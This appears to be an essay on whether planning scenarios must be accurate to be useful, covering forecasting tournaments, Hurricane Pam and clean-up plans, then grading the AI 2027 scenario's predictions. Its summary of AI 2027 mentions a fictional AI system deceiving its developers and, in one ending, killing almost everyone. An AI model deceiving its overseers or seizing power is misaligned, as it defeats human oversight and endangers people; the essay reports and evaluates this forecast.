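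Planners at Shell would object that they don't ask managers for probabilities. This means no one writes down probabilities that add up incorrectly, but a manager deciding how much to spend on a cheaper platform still has to weigh one future against another, and may give too much weight to the one with the best story.

Tetlock did find one benefit. People who know how events turned out tend to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. When experts worked through other ways past events could have gone, they remembered their forecasts more accurately, though still with some bias. Remembering their errors gives experts a chance to learn from them.

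### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training, or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. From September 2011 to April 2012, the volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister by the end of the year.

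The researchers graded them with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The tournament's version adds up the squares for every possible outcome, so a forecaster who gave an event a 90 per cent chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't.

People with scenario training made more accurate forecasts than people with no training, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain was small, and people with probability training did better still. In a question's first week, volunteers who worked alone averaged 0.41 with scenario training and 0.44 without (lower scores are better). The scores were the same in the middle two weeks, and in the last week they were 0.29 with the training and 0.31 without. Volunteers who worked in teams gained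 more in the first week, averaging 0.36 with the training and 0.42 without, but by the last week the teams with scenario training did slightly worse than those without it. Perhaps imagining different outcomes helps most before there is much news to go on.

The scenario training experiment by Mellers and colleagues is the best evidence that scenarios can make beliefs more accurate. It randomly assigned volunteers to training and scored their forecasts of real events over months, and it supports the weak claim that planning has some benefit besides prediction. But the lesson also warned volunteers against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that added up to more than 1, as Tetlock's foxes had done. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes the lesson as a procedure for thinking a problem through, including checking assumptions and considering best and worst cases.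 The improvement may have come from imagining scenarios, from checking the arithmetic of the probabilities, or from both. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year and kept the probability training.

Tetlock still sees a use for scenarios. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) discuss their proposal to combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting.

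Role-play has predicted people's decisions better than solitary imagination. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) summarises work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in real conflicts. Both experts and novices predicted very poorly when they imagined themselves in another person's position. When people played the two sides and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. One person can't easily work out how several people with different aims will react to each other.

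This result is encouraging for wargames, but it concerns only the game's accuracy as a forecast. The researchers compared the role-play's outcome with that of the conflict. They did not test whether the players judged the next conflict any better, which is what the Naval War College hoped its students would do.

### Writing a scenario and reading one

Planning as learning is a claim about the people who do the planning, but many of the experiments tested something easier, which was whether people benefit from scenarios that somebody else wrote. The students in the Goodwin and colleagues and Kuhn and Sniezek studies read short texts. The transport experts spent a whole day on their scenarios, but the researchers had written them. Poor results in these experiments may therefore be weak evidence about whether people learn from writing their own scenarios.

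Scenario writers may do better. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Ian Newby-Clark and others as evidence that people who produce their own scenarios find them more plausible and are less overconfident. But according to its title, people "disregard pessimistic scenarios" when they predict how long a task will take, so writing down what could go wrong doesn't guarantee that anyone will allow for it. And if more detail makes a future seem likelier, as Tetlock's results suggest, the person who spent months supplying that detail may be the most affected.

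*Letters from Future Self* (2025) describes an exercise in which young adults thought about their careers by exchanging letters with themselves three years older. Some wrote the older self's reply, and the researchers also tried having an AI system play that part. Those who wrote the reply themselves said it made them reflect and gave them a clearer picture of the life they wanted. They also found it hard work, and some struggled to imagine three years ahead. These reports describe how the exercise felt, and a clear picture of one's future job may still be quite wrong.

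A proper test would have one group write a scenario, a second group read it, and a third spend the same hours on ordinary research into the subject. All three would forecast the same events, including some the scenario didn't cover, and forecast again a year or two later. Phadnis and colleagues also called for a study over time, because their experts had used scenarios for one day while Shell's managers used them for years, and because nobody had measured how long the effect of even one day lasts.

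## Whether learning from a plan depends on its accuracy

Even without such a study, there is an argument against the strong claim that accuracy is irrelevant to a plan's worth. People learn when their beliefs improve or when they get better at doing something. A belief about the world improves only if it gets closer to the truth. So if a scenario misdescribes how the world works and its writers come to believe it, they have acquired a false belief, however hard they worked on the scenario.

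A critic might object to the second step because false beliefs are sometimes useful. Someone who thinks his brakes are worse than they are may drive more safely. An example with numbers shows when a false belief helps.

### A plant that can cope with cheap oil

Suppose an oil company is about to build a plant. For an extra $10 million, it can build a flexible version, which will save $50 million if the oil price collapses and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a collapse is p, the flexible version is worth $(50p − 10) million on average, so it pays only if p is above 20 per cent.

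The manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the oil price will collapse. At that probability the flexible plant is worth −5, so she rejects it. She then spends a week on a planning exercise about a collapse, and afterwards believes the chance is 40 per cent. The flexible plant now looks worth +10, so she builds it.

Whether the exercise helped depends on the true chance of a price collapse, which is roughly how often prices collapse in situations like hers. If it is 40 per cent, the exercise gained the company 10. If it is 10 per cent, her original estimate was right and the exercise lost the company 5. She would remember the week the same way in either case and recommend the exercise just as warmly to other managers.

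She can't tell from the outcome either. Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent and ten managers build the flexible plant after the same exercise. On average, nine lose 10 each and one gains 40, so together they lose 50. But business writers will mostly want to interview the one who succeeded, as with Honda.

The argument doesn't require exact accuracy. If the true chance is 25 per cent, a manager who believes it is 40 per cent still gains 2.5 by building, because both figures are above the 20 per cent threshold. A defender of vivid scenarios can also argue that alarming everybody may bring a net benefit. If half the managers face a 40 per cent chance of a collapse and half face 10 per cent, the exercise gains 2.5 per manager on average, even though it misleads half of them. But if fewer than a third face the higher chance, the average becomes a loss, so this defence still depends on a fairly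 accurate estimate of how often the alarm is justified.

### Lessons that don't need the scenario to come true

Much of what people learn from planning is about present conditions, such as the strength of the pavement at Gander, so it can be true even if the plan's forecast is wrong. A hospital that plans for an earthquake may discover that its generator has fuel for only six hours. That is worth knowing before any power cut, even if the earthquake never comes.

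People who plan together also get to know one another and learn whom to call and who can approve what. These benefits depend even less on accuracy, since colleagues could gain them while planning for an impossible emergency. But for the same reason, they are a weak defence of any particular scenario. If a week spent planning for almost any emergency would have taught people to work together, that benefit can't justify months of research into one of them.

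Planning can also produce conditional lessons ("if X happens, our plan fails at Y"). Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how professionals make decisions, devised a method called the premortem that is good at finding these lessons and doesn't require anyone to think failure is likely. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how it works. A team goes over its plan, then imagines that the project has been a disaster. Each member has two minutes to write down why, and the facilitator collects the reasons one person at a time, starting with the leader. People think of more criticisms when they are told that a failure is certain than when they are asked whether it might happen, and the method makes it acceptable to voice doubts they have been keeping quiet about.

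A true conditional lesson may be worthless if its condition is unlikely. "If somebody steals all our forklift trucks, the warehouse will stop" is true of many companies, but few of them should spend a day planning for it. Suppose that a planning exercise takes managers' time worth 1 unit, and that what they learn will save 50 units if the oil price collapses. With a 10 per cent chance of a collapse, the lesson is worth 5 units, so the exercise is worthwhile. With a 1 per cent chance, the lesson is equally true but worth only 0.5 units, which is less than the value of the time spent on it.

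Planners can imagine far more disasters than they have time to study, so they have to choose which ones to study, as Shell's planners did when they picked cheap oil. Choosing well takes some judgment of what is likely. The second half of the lesson, that the plan would fail at Y, also has to be accurate. If it isn't, the managers will spend money protecting the wrong thing.

### Right about dates, events or causes

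A scenario can be accurate about events, their dates or their causes, and it can be right about one of these without being right about the others.

Dates usually matter least to what people learn. If the flexible plant will run for thirty years, it matters little whether the price collapses in its fourth year or its seventh. But dates matter a great deal when a preparation expires, like a stock of vaccine, or takes so long that people have to start by a certain time.

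Knowledge of causes is the most useful, because people can apply it to situations that the scenario left out. A manager who understands why oil producers might cut their output can recognise the danger even if it starts in a country she never considered. Wildavsky held that "planning requires causal knowledge," a line that appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Discussion questions on Wildavsky*.

Someone can predict events correctly and still misunderstand what causes them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands in between. His forecasts were accurate because he was spreading the disease, and each success made him more confident in his method.

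### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days in Louisiana working out how to respond to an imaginary hurricane called Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter in the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, which struck the following year, describes how the exercise came about. State officials had first asked for the money in August 2000. When it came, they had only six weeks, too little time to follow the usual order of writing a plan and then testing it, so they ran the exercise first and wrote the plan from the results.

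The planners imagined a slow storm that flooded New Orleans. They expected 200,000 to 300,000 people to need evacuating after it struck, hospital generators to run out of fuel, and many rescuers to become victims. Thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, and most of what they expected happened.

The planners were right about the main events and had not predicted a date, but they greatly overestimated deaths. They expected 67,000, whereas *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, gives a total of more than 1,500. The toll was lower partly because most residents left before the storm. A 2001 FEMA work plan had come much closer by suggesting 5,000 dead in the city. The error probably did little harm, since either estimate would have justified hiring every available bus in the state.

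The planners were also partly wrong about what would cause the flooding. According to *Hurricane Pam Exercise*, an online account, nobody in the exercise anticipated that the levees, the banks that keep water out of the city, would fail. Many of them broke in Katrina. In *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (Government Executive, 2006), Senator Susan Collins is reported as explaining that the states had wanted to simulate a storm that breached the levees but settled for a milder one after budget cuts. How the water got in hardly matters to a rescuer in a boat, but it is the most important part of the scenario for an engineer who could have strengthened a levee.

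An accurate scenario was not enough to make the response to Katrina go well, though parts of it did. Rescuers took people to the kind of medical sorting stations that planners had designed in the exercise, and the federal official in charge in Louisiana brought in the contractor's staff to remind everyone what they had agreed to do. The plan was for boats and helicopters to carry people to the nearest dry ground, and for other vehicles to collect them from there. In many places the second stage never happened, and people waited for days without food or water.

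The planners had foreseen this problem at a follow-up workshop in July 2005, where they noted that transport planning was less than 10 per cent done. Their timeline required 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before a hurricane struck. The head of the city's emergency office told them he had buses but not enough qualified drivers. No level of government then arranged the buses and drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck, at about the time the buses and drivers should have been ready.

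This conditional lesson was true, its condition was likely, and the people who needed it knew it. It still failed for mundane reasons. For example, FEMA couldn't find $15,000 in September 2004 for travel to an earlier workshop. Senate investigators concluded that "far too many" of the lessons had not been applied. So an accurate scenario doesn't guarantee a good response, and neither does learning from it if planners can't get anyone to pay to apply the lessons.

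It is hard to say how much the exercise helped. FEMA's former director of response thought the response would have gone even worse without it. Beriwal (2006) defended it before the Senate in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, but her company had run it. Nobody can compare New Orleans with a similar city that flooded without an exercise like Pam. It seems clear, though, that the sorting stations were useful because a flood came. If an earthquake had struck instead, the participants would still have known one another, but much of the 120-page draft plan would have been irrelevant.

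### Plans that reassure

The people who planned for Pam wanted to know what would go wrong. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) studies plans whose makers seem to have had another purpose. He describes managers and experts who thought they could rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown, or clean up an enormous oil spill. He calls their plans "fantasy documents", which have almost no chance of working but reassure people that somebody is in control. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, notes that even organisations whose work is very dangerous plan this way.

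One of Clarke's cases is Prince William Sound in Alaska, where oil companies had plans for cleaning up a large spill. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The barge that was supposed to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service, and it took about fourteen hours to reach the ship. Clarke also commented on the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. BP's response plan for the Gulf listed walruses, which don't live there, among the animals to protect, presumably because somebody had copied the passage from a plan for the Arctic.

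Whoever included walruses in a plan for the Gulf of Mexico was not learning about the Gulf. Eisenhower could fairly reply that copying an old document isn't planning. But an outsider can't tell from a finished plan whether any planning took place. Better evidence would be that the planners bought equipment, held a drill, or changed the plan because of something unwelcome they learned.

Clarke's cases also include plans that are wrong about what an organisation can do, rather than about what might happen. An oil company can describe a possible spill quite well and still overestimate how much of the oil it could recover. If it publishes a confident plan anyway, it hides the lesson that it can't clean up a spill that big from the public, and perhaps from its own managers. Clarke concludes that society would be safer if organisations could admit their limits.

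### Forecasting as practice

De Geus wanted managers to practise, as pilots do in a simulator. Forecasting can also be practice if people find out how accurate their forecasts were.

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions are remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both thought that people develop skilled intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to offer reliable clues and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, because burning buildings show warning signs before they collapse and he soon learns whether he read them correctly. A stock picker doesn't meet the first, because any reliable public clue would already have moved the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe these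 two conditions as a consensus that has emerged among researchers since the 1990s.

A scenario exercise usually fails the second condition. The manager who imagined a collapse in the oil price got no feedback on whether she had imagined it well. Kahneman and Klein do count imagined fires as part of a commander's experience, which helps de Geus's case, but the commander has also been to real fires, where he could find out what he had imagined wrongly. Kahneman and Klein class warfare, like poker, as uncertain but possible to get better at, so officers could in principle have gained skill from the games at Newport, within the limits of the umpires' rules.

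People can't make up for missing feedback by asking themselves how much they have learned. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell who would do well. The feeling persisted even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right, which is a good reason to discount the manager's enthusiasm for her week of planning.

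The forecasting tournament that tested scenario training also shows how practice with scores can help forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, the team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, told its volunteers how accurate they were and ranked the best on leader boards. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the volunteers made about 199 events over two years. Those who were more accurate than others tended to remain so.

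The tournament's probability training taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. The table gives average Brier scores from Mellers and colleagues, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
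| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, in teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, "superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gains can be credited to training and teamwork. Training alone produced a modest gain of about 9 per cent in the first week, which is good for a 45-minute lesson. The superforecasters' results need more caution. They were the top 2 per cent from the first year, and the project put them in special teams, so their scores reflect selection as well as teamwork. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. But luck alone doesn't explain their scores. Lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters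 as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not, two years in a row.

The evidence that scoring taught people anything is weaker, because everyone received scores and so there was no comparison group. Mellers and colleagues point out that the volunteers were well calibrated, meaning their probabilities roughly matched how often events occurred. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who also find out quickly whether they were right, are well calibrated too. But the project later found that volunteers with a year's experience were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Feedback may be necessary for learning without being sufficient.

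The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, while an oil platform takes years to build. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was impossible because history is too complex. They also warned that professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgments can become overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. A planner who forecasts next quarter's oil price well may not be able to forecast well over the thirty-year life of a plant.

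### "We learned a lot"

When a forecast fails, its author can say that the forecast was never the point and that everyone involved learned a lot. This may well be true, but the author could say it after any failure. The manager with the flexible plant would say it whether the exercise had gained her company 10 or lost it 5. *If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing* (Wildavsky, 1973) lists several contradictory explanations for disappointing plans, such as that the planners were too ambitious and that they were not ambitious enough.

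The defence that a scenario taught its writers something is most suspicious when the author changes the standard after publication. Exact dates and vivid detail attract readers, who take them as a sign that the author knows what is coming. If the dates pass without the predicted events and the author then asks readers to judge the work by what its writers learned, the author has had the attention a forecast gets without the risk of being judged wrong. An author who said at the start that the dates were only illustrative has a much better case.

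Planners who have learned something can usually say what it was. For example, an accountant could check the claim "We learned that at $16 a barrel we would run out of cash in eight months." Writing down beliefs and probabilities before the exercise also helps, because people misremember their old forecasts, as Tetlock found. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends public competitions partly because they show who is more accurate, and on which topics.

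We can score people's forecasts without condemning them for one miss. In September 2011 a forecasting tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, the rate at which such clashes occurred over four months, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, which the tournament counted as such a clash. The trained teams averaged a very poor 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone. Anyone who doubted their judgment could check their scores on the year's other 84 questions, so they didn't need to defend themselves by saying they had learned a lot.

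## Judging AI 2027 by the accuracy of its predictions

*AI 2027* is a story, but it also contains many separate claims that readers can check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it on 3 April 2025 with four co-authors: Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who was finishing degrees in computer science at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

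AI 2027 was written in order, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company focused on building AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model. In March OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By the end of the year its systems outperform people at everything.

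AI 2027 has two endings. In both, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. In the "race" ending, the company carries on for fear of China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to systems that people can monitor, and humanity survives, though a small group ends up with alarming power. The slowdown ending was added after the race ending was finished, partly to show a more hopeful outcome, so it wasn't chosen only for being likely.

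Even so, they wrote that the scenario was not a recommendation and that "our goal is predictive accuracy". They hoped that concrete predictions would let people work out years later who had been right. So it is fair to judge the scenario by its accuracy, though it may also have other uses.

### The most likely year

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AI to overtake people in 2027. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose she gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 12 per cent and 2030 10 per cent, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't happen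 in 2027.

Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the timelines forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Someone who read only the story would not have known about either view.

Writing a scenario in order can also make its events happen too quickly. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 60 per cent chance of taking two months and a 40 per cent chance of taking eight. If the writer always picks the more likely option, the five steps will take ten months. But the chance that all five take two months each is only about 8 per cent. The most likely total is 22 months, with two of the steps delayed. Kokotajlo's team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, so its events may happen too quickly even if each period seemed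 realistic.

### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". *AI 2027* lists four predictions that the earlier scenario got right. Two are chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and inference scaling, in which a model gets better answers by computing for longer. The other two are sweeping controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs.

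He also got many things wrong, as the team admits. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened. He thought AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing it at a strong human level in 2022.

The four hits are impressive for 2021, but the team chose them afterwards, and any long scenario will contain some hits. They would be better evidence if somebody had listed all of the scenario's claims before checking how each turned out.

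### How the team graded itself

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with what had happened. It estimated a pace for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the actual pace was about a third of the scenario's.

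Some predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, although the team doubted that any company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

The team averaged the results by category and concluded that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The team preferred the 65 per cent figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider a less central measure of progress. They deserve some credit for choosing the least flattering figure, but a reader who thinks computing power matters more could honestly report 84 per cent from the same data.

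They then used the result to revise their dates. In the story, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

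The team judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants in 2025, and the agents struggled to attract users, while more specialised ones began to change programming. The team had expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind it, but the gap between the leading American companies was roughly zero to two months. They also admitted that some of their claims, such as companies giving their models a written specification, were already true when they published them.

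### Who checks the graders

The people who graded AI 2027 had also written it, which is common. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), for example, grades the annual report's own forecasts. It records two hits, three misses and five "partials" for 2025, and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion. A calculated pace leaves less room for generous grading than a "partial" does, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. But the AI 2027 team still chose which claims to count and how to measure them.

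Press coverage doesn't always add an independent check. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) also reports that consumer agents disappointed, citing a shopping feature that OpenAI tested with Walmart, but it repeats the team's own figure for the overall pace.

Outsiders have published partial checks of the predictions on internet forums. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) concluded in July 2025 that agents were behind schedule, when about 13 per cent of the time until the scenario's self-improving AI had passed. An AI 2027 author replied that the team's median forecasts by then ranged from roughly 2028 to 2033.

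That autumn another post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was much more favourable. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in software. The post found that an Anthropic model had reached 82 per cent by the end of September, and called this remarkably close. The AI 2027 team itself, however, called progress on the test "surprisingly slow".

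The two verdicts differ, even though the prediction gives an exact number and a date, partly because they use different scores for the same model. The team used a score of 74.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.1, while the forum post used 80. The gap is probably because AI companies often publish a second, higher score, for which the model makes several attempts and a program picks the best. The team put the starting point at 72 per cent, so the predicted gain was 13 points. The model gained 2.5 points by the team's score, about 0.2 of the predicted pace, and 8 points by the post's score, about 0.6 of that pace. A forum user called tdko put the starting point at about 64 per cent, which would make the pace 0.5 even with the team's lower score.

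Kokotajlo's team was too optimistic about the SWE-bench Verified test in much the same way as other forecasters, but did better on revenue, though it had forecast only one company's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey from the start of that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best system to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI wrote the analysis with the AI Futures Project, so it is only partly independent.

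### The August regrading

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the story's pace. Kokotajlo used 75 per cent for his own forecast.

The new figure isn't directly comparable with February's 65 per cent, because the team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. The two totals therefore don't show how much actual progress had sped up.

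The team thought the story's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next part, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects and gathers their computers in one protected zone. The team isn't expert on China but thought it would probably have heard if this had happened.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the least accurate numerical prediction was how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey the team had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The team thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, but it kept the miss in the results.

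AI 2027 also scored low on how much AI was speeding up AI research. The team had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, before a randomised trial found that experienced programmers worked *more slowly* with the AI tools of the time. Because the real starting point was lower, progress from it looked poor compared with the scenario. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grading too harsh. That is a reasonable point about the pace of progress, but the scenario was still wrong about the starting point.

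### Scoring a story

A pace measures how fast events are moving, but not whether the forecasters were as confident as they should have been. The Brier score measures that, but it requires probabilities. It also requires separate claims, because nobody should expect a long story to come true in full.

Suppose a scenario makes twenty independent claims, and its author gives each an 80 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that all twenty come true is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1.2 per cent. If critics require every claim to come true, the scenario will almost certainly fail, even if all her probabilities were exactly right.

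Scored one claim at a time, she should do well. When a claim comes true, it scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. When it doesn't, it scores 0.8², or 0.64. If she is well calibrated, four-fifths of her claims will come true, so she can expect an average of

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives every claim a 50 per cent chance always scores 0.25. The forecasting tournament's version of the score doubles that figure. A forecaster who gives each of twenty claims an 80 per cent chance should still expect four to fail, and a hostile critic could write an article about those four.

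The claims in a real scenario aren't independent. A chip shortage, for example, may set back training runs, revenue and coding agents together. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is therefore higher than 1.2 per cent, but twenty correct predictions may result from one good guess.

*AI 2027* gives no probability for most of its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from the story alone. Someone would have to list the claims, define what counts as each one coming true, set deadlines, and get the authors' probabilities before the outcomes were known. The score depends heavily on those probabilities. When China failed to merge its AI projects, the Brier penalty would have been 0.09 if the authors had given the merger a 30 per cent chance, but 0.81 if they had given it 90 per cent.

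Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how much work it takes to make even one prediction testable. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research gives it some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out what the phrase means and what should happen before then if the prediction is right. Kokotajlo's team, by contrast, included many intermediate claims in AI 2027, so people could start grading the scenario within four months.

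### titotal and the timelines model

The dates in the story drew on a mathematical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The model relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. The model gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

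In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. His main objection was to this shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in about four years, whether AI can manage one-second tasks or one-hour tasks today. So the forecast depended much more on the assumed 10 per cent, for which there was little evidence, than on what AI could actually do.

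He also pointed out that a graph the team had shared widely did not match the model. That August, tdko compared the graph with METR's result for GPT-5. The graph predicted that AI systems would complete four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 managed only 25-minute tasks at that success rate. The team confirmed that the curve was wrong and replaced it in December.

Because of the mistake, the same prediction can be graded in two ways. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The first figure is a better measure of the model's quality, but the second is a fairer grade for the publication because readers could rely only on the graph they had seen.

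The team accepted several corrections. In July 2025 it moved the model's median a year and a half later, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility, and by the end of the year it had built a new model. Lifland replied to titotal that flaws in the model do not disprove the value of the exercise. He had never fully trusted the model himself. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for whatever it left out.

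Lifland's reply is correct but incomplete. The scenario's account of how coding agents would develop doesn't depend on the shape of one curve, but its dates partly did, and without a defensible date the scenario loses much of its urgency.

### What the early grades don't test

*AI 2027* warned that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. For the first two years, it mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. A commenter in a forum discussion started by the user sorenj likewise said that the early results came from the part of the story that was easy to predict.

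Easy predictions also do little to distinguish the scenario from rival views. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could have expected OpenAI's revenue to grow too. If a believer in the scenario gave that growth a 70 per cent chance and a sceptic gave it 60 per cent, the growth favours the believer's view by only 7 to 6.

A forecast can be right about most things and still get the main date wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the growth of computing power to estimate when AI would match human abilities. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing the current boom and getting most of her premises right. But her forecast centred on the 2050s, which he now thinks is about twenty years too late. She had assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was nearer 200 per cent.

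The most important premise in AI 2027 is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Measuring progress as a constant fraction of the scenario's pace can't test this premise, because it assumes that events follow the same curve, only more slowly. Events could catch up with the scenario after a slow start if the feedback is as strong as in AI 2027, but they will fall further behind every month if it is weak.

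Substantial evidence on this came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast (range 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI.

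Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the story on this measure. In August, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The original story had therefore done better on the central premise than the model the team built to improve on it.

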